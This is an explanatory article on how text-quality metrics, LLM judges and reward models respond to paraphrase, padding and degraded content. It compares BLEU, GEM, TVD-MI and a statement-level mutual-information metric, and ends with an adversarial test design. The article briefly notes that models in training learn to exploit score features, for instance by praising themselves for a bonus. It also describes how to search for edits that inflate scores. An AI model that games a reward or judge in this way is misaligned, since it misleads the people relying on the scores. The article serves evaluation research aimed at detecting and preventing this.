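Sometimes a metric is only meant to predict ratings. A website that wants to predict which reviews its readers will mark as helpful should take length into account if readers reward it. Messick makes the same distinction for a subject test that demands good reading. The reading demands are relevant if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that also requires reading, but not if the score is supposed to show knowledge of the subject. A metric that rewards padding may therefore predict ratings well but measure informativeness poorly, and its developers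 should state in the documentation which of the two it is meant to do.

Researchers have had the same argument about human essay graders. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* reports that length affected highly trained raters' scores even after allowing for the writers' language proficiency. Researchers still disagree about whether length is part of writing ability or a source of bias. In an earlier book chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman notes that advocates of automated scoring first justified it by its close agreement with human graders, a justification that proved insufficient.

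Human scores are also not a fixed standard. In the 2013 study of shell language, essays got lower scores when they were rescored, which the researchers attribute to leniency in the original scoring. A safer guide than an overall rating is the narrower question used earlier to verify edits, whether one version tells the reader anything new.

### When a shift changes a ranking

If every system's score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The table shows three invented systems under four conditions.

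| System | Nobody pads | All pad and gain 0.4 | Only C pads and gains 0.4 | All pad and gain different amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | C, B, A |

Two systems swap ranks when the lower one's gain exceeds the higher one's by more than the original gap between their scores. In the third condition, C gains 0.4 points and B gains nothing, so C overtakes B despite starting 0.3 behind. In the last condition, A gains 0.1, B 0.4 and C 0.8, so the whole order reverses even though every system padded its texts.

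A uniform shift is still harmful if the score has an absolute meaning. With a pass mark of 6.0, padding every text turns B's fail into a pass. The shift would also make this year's padded texts look better than last year's concise ones.

Scores probably seldom shift by the same amount for every text. Strong texts have less room to rise on a bounded scale, and in scores that average over claims, adding trivial claims helps the least accurate texts most. The stock promise in Walsh and Ivan's experiment also seems to have helped weak answers more than strong ones. It raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28 and reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, while naming the skill or restating the scenario reduced the standard deviation only to about 1.15.

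Memorized text may have raised e-rater's GRE scores on a large scale. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, a standardized mean difference of 0.60. The ETS researchers suggest that coaching schools there may have taught students to memorize long passages. A human rater may recognize such a passage as partly off topic, while its good grammar and structure raise the e-rater score. E-rater also gave African American test takers lower scores than human raters did.

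Ramineni and Williamson (2018) investigated such group differences in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. Barkaoui and Woodworth summarize the study as finding that e-rater was less severe than human raters on language errors, gave too much weight to organization and development, and occasionally gave too little to content. These studies compare a program with people, not an essay with its edited version, so some of the gap could come from the human raters. But they show that a program can agree well with people overall and still treat groups of writers differently.

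The average score change across one pool of texts can't show whether a ranking of systems can be trusted. A better test is to edit the outputs of every system on the leaderboard and compare how much each system's scores change. If paraphrase raises the scores of a system with rough prose but barely changes those of a polished system, some of the original gap between them came from style.

### Edits that nobody makes

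Few reviewers would end a report with "Peer review is an important part of science," so one could dismiss a rise caused by this sentence as an artifact of the test. The calculation of irrelevant variance partly supports this objection, because a metric's tendency to reward filler has little effect on its results if real texts contain hardly any filler and nobody gains from a higher score. A team that uses a metric privately to sort drafts may reasonably accept this flaw.

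The objection fails once someone optimizes the score. The students in Perelman's example can raise their scores without writing nonsense by using more words and rarer ones, as test-preparation companies teach them to do. Models can learn to exploit such features during training without being taught, as the small models did when they learned to praise themselves for a bonus. They can also learn combinations, which raised essay scores far more than repetition alone in tests by Higgins and colleagues. The change in score from one fixed edit is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what optimization could achieve. In 2026, Xu and colleagues recommended adding tests in which an adversary searches for edits that raise the score.

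Artificial edits can also test a specific claim about what a score means, even if nobody makes them in ordinary use. Messick thinks that how scores respond to experimental manipulation is probably more illuminating than how they correlate with other measures.

### What a fall means

A fall in score after a faithful paraphrase harms honest writers who happen to use different words from the reference, and a test that looks only for increases misses it. The fall can also create an opportunity to cheat, because the edit can be reversed. Paraphrasing lowered the BLEU scores of peer reviews by almost a full standard deviation, so changing those paraphrases back into the originals would raise them by the same amount. Someone who wanted a high BLEU score would start with an unusual review and replace its wording with the headings and stock phrases that other reviewers use. A test that only paraphrases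 typical human reviews would miss this strategy.

In the 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, BLEU passed all three tests for score increases because its scores fell after both paraphrases and after padding. But its correlation with an instructor's grades for about 180 peer evaluations of student project proposals was only 0.02. The GPT-4o judge failed all three tests and had a correlation of 0.54. The 2026 study reports 0.26 for BLEU on what appears to be the same dataset, so the figure depends on how researchers calculate it, but even 0.26 is far below the judges' correlations. BLEU also failed to penalize reviews in which bland sentences had replaced every second sentence. Passing the tests for increases is therefore not evidence that BLEU measures informativeness.

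A fall in score after padding is harder to interpret, because trimming, the reverse edit, often improves a text. Walsh and Ivan consider the lower scores for repeated answers desirable, as a sign that precise answers matter. But they also list structure and organization as irrelevant to their test, and a repeated answer describes the same behavior as the original. By their own definition of the construct, part of the fall seems to reflect something the test isn't meant to measure. Lowering the score is still a safer error than raising it, as an earlier transformer-based scorer they cite did when it gave repeated essays an extra 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

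### Correlation and robustness can come apart

In the 2026 study, an LLM judge had the highest correlation with human ratings on each of the four rated datasets, even though the judges failed 18 to 26 of the 30 manipulation tests. The table separates the paraphrase and padding tests from those that changed a text's stance or the strength of its claims.

| Judge | Average correlation with ratings | Rises after paraphrase, of 7 | Rises after padding, of 7 | Rises after changes of stance or strength, of 16 |
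|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 7 | 3 | 16 |

Most of the failures came from changes of stance or strength. Counting only paraphrase and padding, each judge failed between 5 and 10 of 14 tests. By that count, the two judges with the best correlations were also the most robust, so correlation and robustness aren't opposed. But even the best judge's scores rose in more than a third of these tests.

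The correlation between a metric's scores and the original ratings does not change when the same amount is added to every score. If padding raised every text's score by half a point, recalculating the correlation on the padded texts would not reveal the shift.

The two kinds of evidence can also disagree in the other direction. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) propose five conditions for a metric of factual accuracy, and list correlation with human judgments separately from sensitivity to errors. They inserted one, two or three errors into accurate summaries and checked whether the score fell each time. They then had people mark the errors in summaries written by a language model.

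FEQA, a metric that generates questions about a summary and looks for the answers in the source, did well on the edited summaries. On one-sentence news summaries, its score fell from 27.9 to 15.8 when three names or other entities were wrong. On the model's own one-sentence news summaries, its correlation with the amount of error was 0.04, whereas a good metric's would be clearly negative. The model's errors were probably subtler or more varied than the inserted ones. ROUGE-L did badly even on the edited summaries, where its score rose slightly with more errors other than wrong entities.

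Gabriel and colleagues found the edits most useful for identifying weak metrics, and conclude that human annotation remains necessary.

### Reading the results together

Paraphrase, padding and degradation results are most informative when read together. The table applies when the metric is meant to measure informativeness and the researcher has verified the edits. "No real change" means that the metric passed an equivalence test. Each diagnosis is a hypothesis to test further, since different causes can produce the same pattern of results.

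| Paraphrase | Padding | Degradation | Likely diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real change | No real change | Clear fall | Responds mainly to content; compare with human ratings next | No metric described so far fits fully |
| No real change | No real change | No real change | Hardly responds to the candidate at all | A metric that gives every text a 5 |
| Rise | No real change | Clear fall | Rewards polish or a familiar style as well as content | Claude Haiku 4.5 on ICLR 2026 reviews |
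| Rise | Rise | Clear fall, but much smaller if bland sentences fill the gaps | Rewards style and probably length as well as content | GPT-4o on ICLR 2023 reviews |
| No real change if the length stays the same | Rise | Fall after deletion, none if filler restores the length | Measures length | A bare word count |
| Large fall | Fall | Smaller fall after deletion than after paraphrase | Depends on exact wording | BLEU on ICLR 2023 reviews |
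| Rise | Fall | Rise after deletion | Rewards short, predictable text | BARTScore precision on ICLR 2023 reviews |
| Any result | Fall about as large as after deletion | Clear fall | Penalizes length too heavily | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second peer-grading set |
| Wide interval around zero | Wide interval around zero | Any result | Too few texts or too noisy a metric to tell | Any metric tested on ten texts with widely varying shifts |

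## Can a metric be built that does not reward paraphrase or padding?

Xu and colleagues introduced a metric in 2026 that comes close. Its score never rose significantly in 30 tests with paraphrase, padding and changes of stance or strength, and it fell significantly in 34 of 37 tests with degradations. But the metric agrees with human ratings much less than an LLM judge does, and the tests used only edits that the researchers had chosen in advance.

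The metric estimates mutual information, which is how much knowing one text reduces uncertainty about another. Here the texts are two reviews of the same paper by different people, whereas an LLM judge assesses how good a review looks. Two people who have read a paper carefully tend to notice some of the same flaws, so one review helps to predict the other, but a sentence about the importance of peer review doesn't help with that prediction.

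### Why editing can't add information

If *X* is the candidate and *Y* the reference, their mutual information in bits is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The fraction compares how often two texts occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated.

Suppose half of all papers are good, and two reviewers each judge a paper correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right on 64% of papers and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. The table gives the probability of each pair of verdicts.

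| | Second reviewer: good | Second reviewer: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: good | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| First reviewer: bad | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Every cell would be 0.25 if the verdicts were unrelated. An agreement therefore contributes log₂(0.34/0.25) = 0.444 bits and a disagreement log₂(0.16/0.25) = −0.644 bits, so

$$I = 0.68 \times 0.444 - 0.32 \times 0.644 = 0.096.$$

If the first reviewer adds the same sentence of filler to each of their verdicts, the verdicts get longer but the four probabilities don't change, so the reviewers still share 0.096 bits. If the first reviewer instead flips 10% of their verdicts at random, agreement falls to 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 64.4%, and the shared information falls to 0.061 bits.

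Both results follow from the data-processing inequality. If someone makes an edited text *X′* from *X* without any further access to *Y*, then

$$I(X';Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

An edit that a reader could undo, such as a faithful paraphrase, leaves the information the same. Deleting criticisms usually reduces it.

The inequality applies to averages over many papers, so a single text can still score higher after an edit that loses information overall. When the two reviewers disagree about one paper, for example, flipping the first verdict changes the value from −0.644 to +0.444.

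It also assumes that the two texts have nothing in common except the task. If GPT-4o wrote all the references, a GPT-4o candidate would predict them well because it shares their writing habits. Xu and colleagues warned in 2024 that their metric might then unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

True mutual information ignores systematic reversal. A reviewer who always reports the opposite of their opinion still shares 0.096 bits with the other reviewer, because anyone who knew the habit could reverse the verdicts. A practical metric has to treat a verdict of "good" as favorable. Scoring the reversed verdicts with the values above gives 0.32 × 0.444 − 0.68 × 0.644 = −0.296, which is a more sensible result than 0.096.

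### GEM, step by step

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible reviews, so a metric has to estimate them. GEM, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model's token probabilities:

1. One model normalizes the candidate and the reference. It rewrites each as a list of judgments that begin with phrases such as "The reviewer criticizes", and leaves out the paper's topic, methods and findings.
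2. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the candidate's list and the role of another reviewer of the same paper. The software supplies the reference's list as the model's answer and records how probable the model finds each token.
3. The software repeats this with "Not Available" in place of the candidate's list.
4. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\text{GEM}(x,y) = \log p(\hat y \mid \hat x) - \log p(\hat y),$$

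where the hats mark the normalized texts.

Here is an invented example for a candidate that criticizes the datasets and the proof:

| Line of the normalized reference | Without the candidate | With the candidate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer criticizes the small number of datasets | −12 | −8 | 4 |
| The reviewer criticizes an unrealistic assumption | −14 | −9 | 5 |
| The reviewer appreciates the clear writing | −7 | −7 | 0 |
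| Total | −33 | −24 | 9 |

Normalization should remove filler and style, but it also removes substance. For example, it reduces "The proof assumes independent noise, but the sensor data are correlated" to a complaint about an unrealistic assumption, so a reviewer who identifies the exact flaw may score no higher than one who complains vaguely.

The subtraction in step 4 makes texts with different references comparable. It can't make GEM more resistant to padding, because log *p*(*ŷ*) is the same before and after an edit to the candidate, so it cancels out of the change in score. Any resistance has to come from the normalization or from the second model being insensitive to filler.

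Both steps seem to improve agreement with people. On student feedback that an instructor had graded, the recall version of BARTScore, which is similar to step 2 without normalization, correlated with the grades at 0.16. Adding the subtraction raised the correlation to 0.30, and adding normalization raised it to 0.43. A variant called GEM-S reached 0.48. It also gives the second model an abstract of the work under review in both runs, so the candidate gets credit only for what the abstract doesn't reveal.

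GEM-S is also better than GEM at detecting reviews that a model wrote from the abstract alone. On the ICLR 2023 data, replacing human reviews with these model-written ones lowered GEM scores by 0.19 standard deviations and GEM-S scores by 0.57. The same replacement had raised the GPT-4o judge's scores.

### GEM depends on the model that normalizes the texts

The effect of paraphrase on GEM scores, like the effect of padding, depends on the normalizing model. In the 2024 tests by Xu and colleagues, GEM passed all three tests for score increases when the normalizing model was GPT-4o but failed two when it was Llama 3.2 90B.

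| Normalizing model | GPT-4o paraphrase | Llama 3.1 paraphrase | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.14 |

The paraphrase results are laid out like the two-judge design for detecting family preference. GPT-4o's paraphrases do better than Llama's by 0.05 when GPT-4o is the normalizer, and worse by 0.26 when Llama is. The difference of about 0.3 suggests that a normalizing model keeps more of what its own family writes, so normalization may bring back the family preference that a mutual-information metric is supposed to avoid. Switching the normalizer to Llama also lowered the metric's correlation with the instructor's grades from 0.43 to 0.27.

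Better probability estimates should bring GEM closer to true mutual information. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained the second model on reviews of 1,000 other ICLR papers. The shifts after paraphrase shrank to about −0.01, but mainly because the trained version was less sensitive to changes of every kind. Deleting half the sentences lowered the score by only 0.16, compared with 0.40 before training, and abstract-only reviews no longer scored significantly lower.

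### Checking claims against a matched and an unrelated reference

TVD-MI, which Robertson and Koyejo proposed in 2025, needs no token probabilities. It estimates a different kind of mutual information, based on total variation:

$$I_{\mathrm{TV}}(X;Y) = \tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\bigl|p(x,y)-p(x)\,p(y)\bigr|.$$

For the two reviewers this is 0.18, and random flipping lowers it to 0.144. The data-processing inequality holds here too. The practical advantage is that it can be estimated from yes-or-no answers about whether two texts are more likely to be about the same task than about different ones. To compute TVD-MI, a language model is asked this question twice, once with the candidate and its matched reference and once with the candidate and a reference from another task. The candidate scores well if the model answers yes to the first and no to the second.

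The weakness is that any review that names its topic gets full marks. The statement-level metric of Xu and colleagues asks a more demanding question. It splits each reference into separate claims and asks whether the candidate supports each one. The score is

$$S = \text{share of matched claims supported} - \text{share of unrelated claims supported}.$$

Suppose the matched reference makes four claims: one dataset isn't enough, the proof assumes independent noise, the noise is correlated, and the paper is clearly written. A reference for another paper says that the paper is clearly written, the baselines are outdated, the code is missing and the user study is too small. The invented review about datasets and noise would then score as follows:

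| Candidate | Matched claims supported | Unrelated claims supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Adds "Peer review is an important part of science" | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Adds "The paper is clearly written" | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Adds "The baselines are outdated" | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Drops the sentence about noise | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |

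Generic praise helps with the matched reference but helps equally with the unrelated one, so it cancels. On average, generic filler should even lower the score slightly. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of matched and unrelated claims that the original supports, and suppose the filler supports any given claim with probability *q*, whatever the paper. The new score is

$$\bigl[a+(1-a)q\bigr]-\bigl[b+(1-b)q\bigr]=(1-q)(a-b).$$

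A sentence that tricked the model into accepting every claim would have *q* = 1 and reduce the score to zero.

Like other recall measures, the metric doesn't penalize a false criticism unless it matches an unrelated reference. It also gives no credit for an insight that the other reviewer missed.

### Why the guarantee is only approximate

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, and a metric only estimates it. Suppose the average score is never more than *ε* from the true value, for original texts and for texts changed by any edit *e* under consideration. Then

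$$\mathbb{E}[S(e(X),Y)] \le I(e(X);Y)+\varepsilon \le I(X;Y)+\varepsilon \le \mathbb{E}[S(X,Y)]+2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step is the inequality. An edit can therefore raise the average score by at most 2*ε*, and is certain to lower it only if the edit destroys more than 2*ε* of information. Paraphrase and padding destroy little or no information, so the bound alone allows their scores to rise. With 0.096 bits of true information and an error of 0.02, the score could rise by 0.04.

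The error must also be small for every edit, including those that produce texts unlike the model's training data. A model that is accurate on ordinary reviews may be inaccurate on a review made of sentence fragments or one that lists every common criticism. A single edit with a large error makes *ε* large and the bound nearly useless.

The statement-level metric has some further protection. Xu and colleagues show that its average score can't exceed the true mutual information, however badly the model answers, so misreading a strange text can only lower its average score. An edit can still raise the score if the model missed information in the original, but only up to the amount the original contained.

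GEM has a similar limit, because wrong probabilities can only reduce the average log-probability of the reference. This fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that GEM scored reorganized reviews higher because the new order made existing content easier to match.

The choice of estimator can matter more than the theory. Xu and colleagues compared 12 designs, including two formulas for total-variation information that have the same expected value if the probabilities are exact. With the same claims and model, one formula correlated with human ratings at 0.47 on the second peer-grading set and the other at −0.40.

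One form of the second formula computes ½|1 − 1/*r*|, where *r* is the ratio *p*(*x*,*y*)/(*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)). A candidate that makes the reference eight times as likely scores 0.44, while one that makes it one-eighth as likely scores 3.5. With exact probabilities, such low ratios would be rare for matched texts, but if a model produces them too often, the metric rewards candidates for contradicting the reference.

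### How the three metrics did in 2026

Xu and colleagues chose one design of each type by its correlation with human ratings before running the editing tests, so they didn't select the metrics for robustness. Claude Haiku 4.5 normalized the texts for GEM and answered the questions for the other two.

| Metric | Rises after paraphrase or padding, of 14 | Rises after changes of stance or strength, of 16 | Degradations missed, of 37 |
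|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Statement-level | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The improvement comes from the design, not just from a capable model, since the same Haiku model gave significantly higher scores in 20 of the 30 tests when used as an ordinary judge.

GEM's seven failures were mostly small. Five were on the ICLR 2026 reviews, where paraphrase raised its score by 0.07, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for the two steadiest LLM judges. Its largest shift after paraphrase was a fall of 0.35 on opinion summaries, which counts as a pass in this test.

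TVD-MI's passes are weaker evidence, because a metric that hardly responds to the candidate would also pass. Replacing ICLR reviews with reviews of other papers lowered its score by nearly nine standard deviations, so it detects the wrong topic very well. But cutting medical answers to about a tenth of their length raised its score by 0.34. A short answer can state its topic as clearly as a long one, and TVD-MI measures little besides topic.

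The first peer-grading set shows how the three metrics respond to different edits:

| Edit | GEM | TVD-MI | Statement-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.06 ± 0.07 | −0.01 ± 0.16 | 0.00 ± 0.07 |
| Padding | +0.06 ± 0.05 | +0.05 ± 0.14 | +0.05 ± 0.06 |
| Half the sentences deleted | −0.46 ± 0.09 | −0.05 ± 0.16 | −0.25 ± 0.11 |
| Overall verdict reversed | −0.39 ± 0.12 | −0.21 ± 0.16 | −0.84 ± 0.19 |

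The statement-level metric's intervals are about as narrow as an LLM judge's, so noise can't explain most of its passes. Its advantage on padding is less clear, because padding raises its score by an estimated fifth of the drop that deletion causes, compared with about a tenth for GPT-5 mini.

Paraphrasing also changed its score, lowering it by 0.12 on the second peer-grading set and 0.14 on the ICLR 2026 reviews. Both drops were significant.

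The statement-level metric missed three degradations, all of them texts that Haiku had written from limited context, which aren't always worse than the originals. The four LLM judges missed between 4 and 10 degradations, so the metric caught only one more than the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The cost in agreement with people

| Metric | Peer grading, set 1 | Peer grading, set 2 | News summaries | Medical answers |
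|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement-level | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Best LLM judge | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

On SummEval, the set of news summaries, the statement-level metric's correlation with human ratings was less than half that of the best judge and slightly below BERTScore's. The ratings average several qualities, including fluency, which a measure of shared information isn't meant to capture. Any preference for length among the raters would lower the correlation further.

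These reasons probably don't account for the whole gap. The statement-level metric compares each candidate with a single matched reference, so its score depends on what one other person happened to mention. Several references per task would reduce this noise, and Xu and colleagues also suggest using more unrelated references. Until the gap narrows, an LLM judge is the better choice for ranking texts whose writers aren't trying to influence the score. The statement-level metric could serve as a check. If training raises the judge's score but leaves the shared information unchanged, the model may just be learning to write what the judge scores highly.

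### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrase

Reward models use no reference, so the methods above don't apply to them directly. Wu and colleagues changed the training instead. For each response *y* with human score *s*, they had Llama 3 70B write a paraphrase *ỹ*, and trained the reward model *r* to minimize

$$\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2+\alpha\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\bigr)^2.$$

The second term penalizes any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase, and *α*, set to 10, controls the strength of this penalty. The first term prevents the model from satisfying the second by giving every text the same score. The table compares ranking accuracy under standard training and the new training.

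| Part of RewardBench | Original texts | Edited texts, all edits | Drop from paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 points |

Training on paraphrases also helped with very different edits, such as typos and changes of format. But the drop in accuracy from original to edited texts can shrink because the model does better on the edited texts or because it does worse on the originals. On ordinary chat, 4.3 points of the reduction came from better results on edited texts and 3.1 from worse results on the originals. On safety, the model got worse on both, so the smaller drop isn't an improvement. When the edits were paraphrases, the drop hardly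 changed for difficult chat and grew slightly for reasoning.

The new reward model was still more useful for choosing outputs. Its results won up to 59% of comparisons when each reward model picked the best of 64 responses or supplied the training data for another model. Llama 3 70B judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so its biases may have influenced both.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, teach a reward model what should and shouldn't change a score. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Its training data also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled "tie". Neither answer is relevant to that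 question, so differences in length or style shouldn't decide between them.

This method doesn't require a list of features to ignore, and it raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. But training on ties between two irrelevant answers only indirectly teaches a model to ignore padding, which requires a relevant answer to tie with a padded version of itself.

### Removing length from a reward model

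*One Bias After Another* (2026) edits a trained reward model without retraining it. Before producing a score, the model represents each text as a long list of numbers, ***h***. The researchers collected these lists for correct solutions to school math problems, both concise and verbose, and took the average difference between the two groups as the "length direction". If ***p*** is that direction scaled to length 1, the correction is

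$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p},$$

which removes the part of the representation that lies along ***p***. The reward model then scores what is left. The table shows how often each of five models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
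| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older model preferred verbose solutions and did no better than chance without that preference. The four newer models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had tried to train out the preference for length. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in every model.

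Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper calls this non-inferior, but uses a margin of 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

The direction this method removes may combine length with detail that deserves credit, because the verbose solutions contained added explanation. The method suits padding better than paraphrase. All five reward models also responded to how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models, and the paper classes this bias as too entangled with content to fix by removing one direction.

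### Correcting scores for length afterwards

Statistical correction adjusts a metric's output without changing the metric itself. In the simplest version, a researcher fits a line that predicts the score from length and subtracts the predicted part. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* fits a regression to the judge's preferences, then uses it to calculate what those preferences would be if the two answers were equally long. This method needs no access to the judge model's internals, and it made the leaderboard agree slightly better with human votes.

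A correction fitted to all prompts together can miss a bias within each prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 words and score 7 and 8, while two answers to a hard question have 300 and 400 words and score 6.5 and 7.5. The longer answer scores one point higher on each question, but the best-fit line through all four scores is flat, so the correction leaves the scores unchanged.

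This matters when a reward model chooses among several answers to the same prompt. In that setting, *One Bias After Another* found that removing the length direction cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Removing the direction also did better than a calibration method of this kind by Huang et al. (2025).

Length correction also treats a useful explanation and an empty sentence of the same length alike, because it uses only the word count. It can't correct for paraphrases that don't change the length.

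### An adversary that searches for new edits

Xu and colleagues left the adversarial tests that they recommend to future work, so their results for the mutual-information metrics cover only fixed edits.

A promising way to attack the statement-level metric is to guess what other reviewers will say. Suppose a review mentions only that a paper trains a model on records from one hospital. A language model could add that the results may not generalize to other hospitals and that the paper should discuss patient privacy. Another reviewer of this paper might well make both points, but a reviewer of an unrelated paper probably wouldn't. The additions would then support matched claims more often than unrelated ones, so their effect wouldn't cancel out as that of generic filler does.

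The data-processing inequality still holds, since the additions follow from what the review already said. But if the metric's model hadn't already inferred them, they would raise the score without anyone reading more of the paper. The metric's misses on texts written from limited context suggest that such additions could raise the score in practice. Choosing the unrelated references from papers on the same topic would make this harder, as would giving the model the abstract in advance, as GEM-S does.

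A simple adaptive test could have a language model write 64 versions of each review without access to the paper, and keep the version with the highest score. That score will be partly due to luck, because even if all 64 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise above the average. The researcher must then score the winning version again, with new model calls and different references, and count only the increase that remains.
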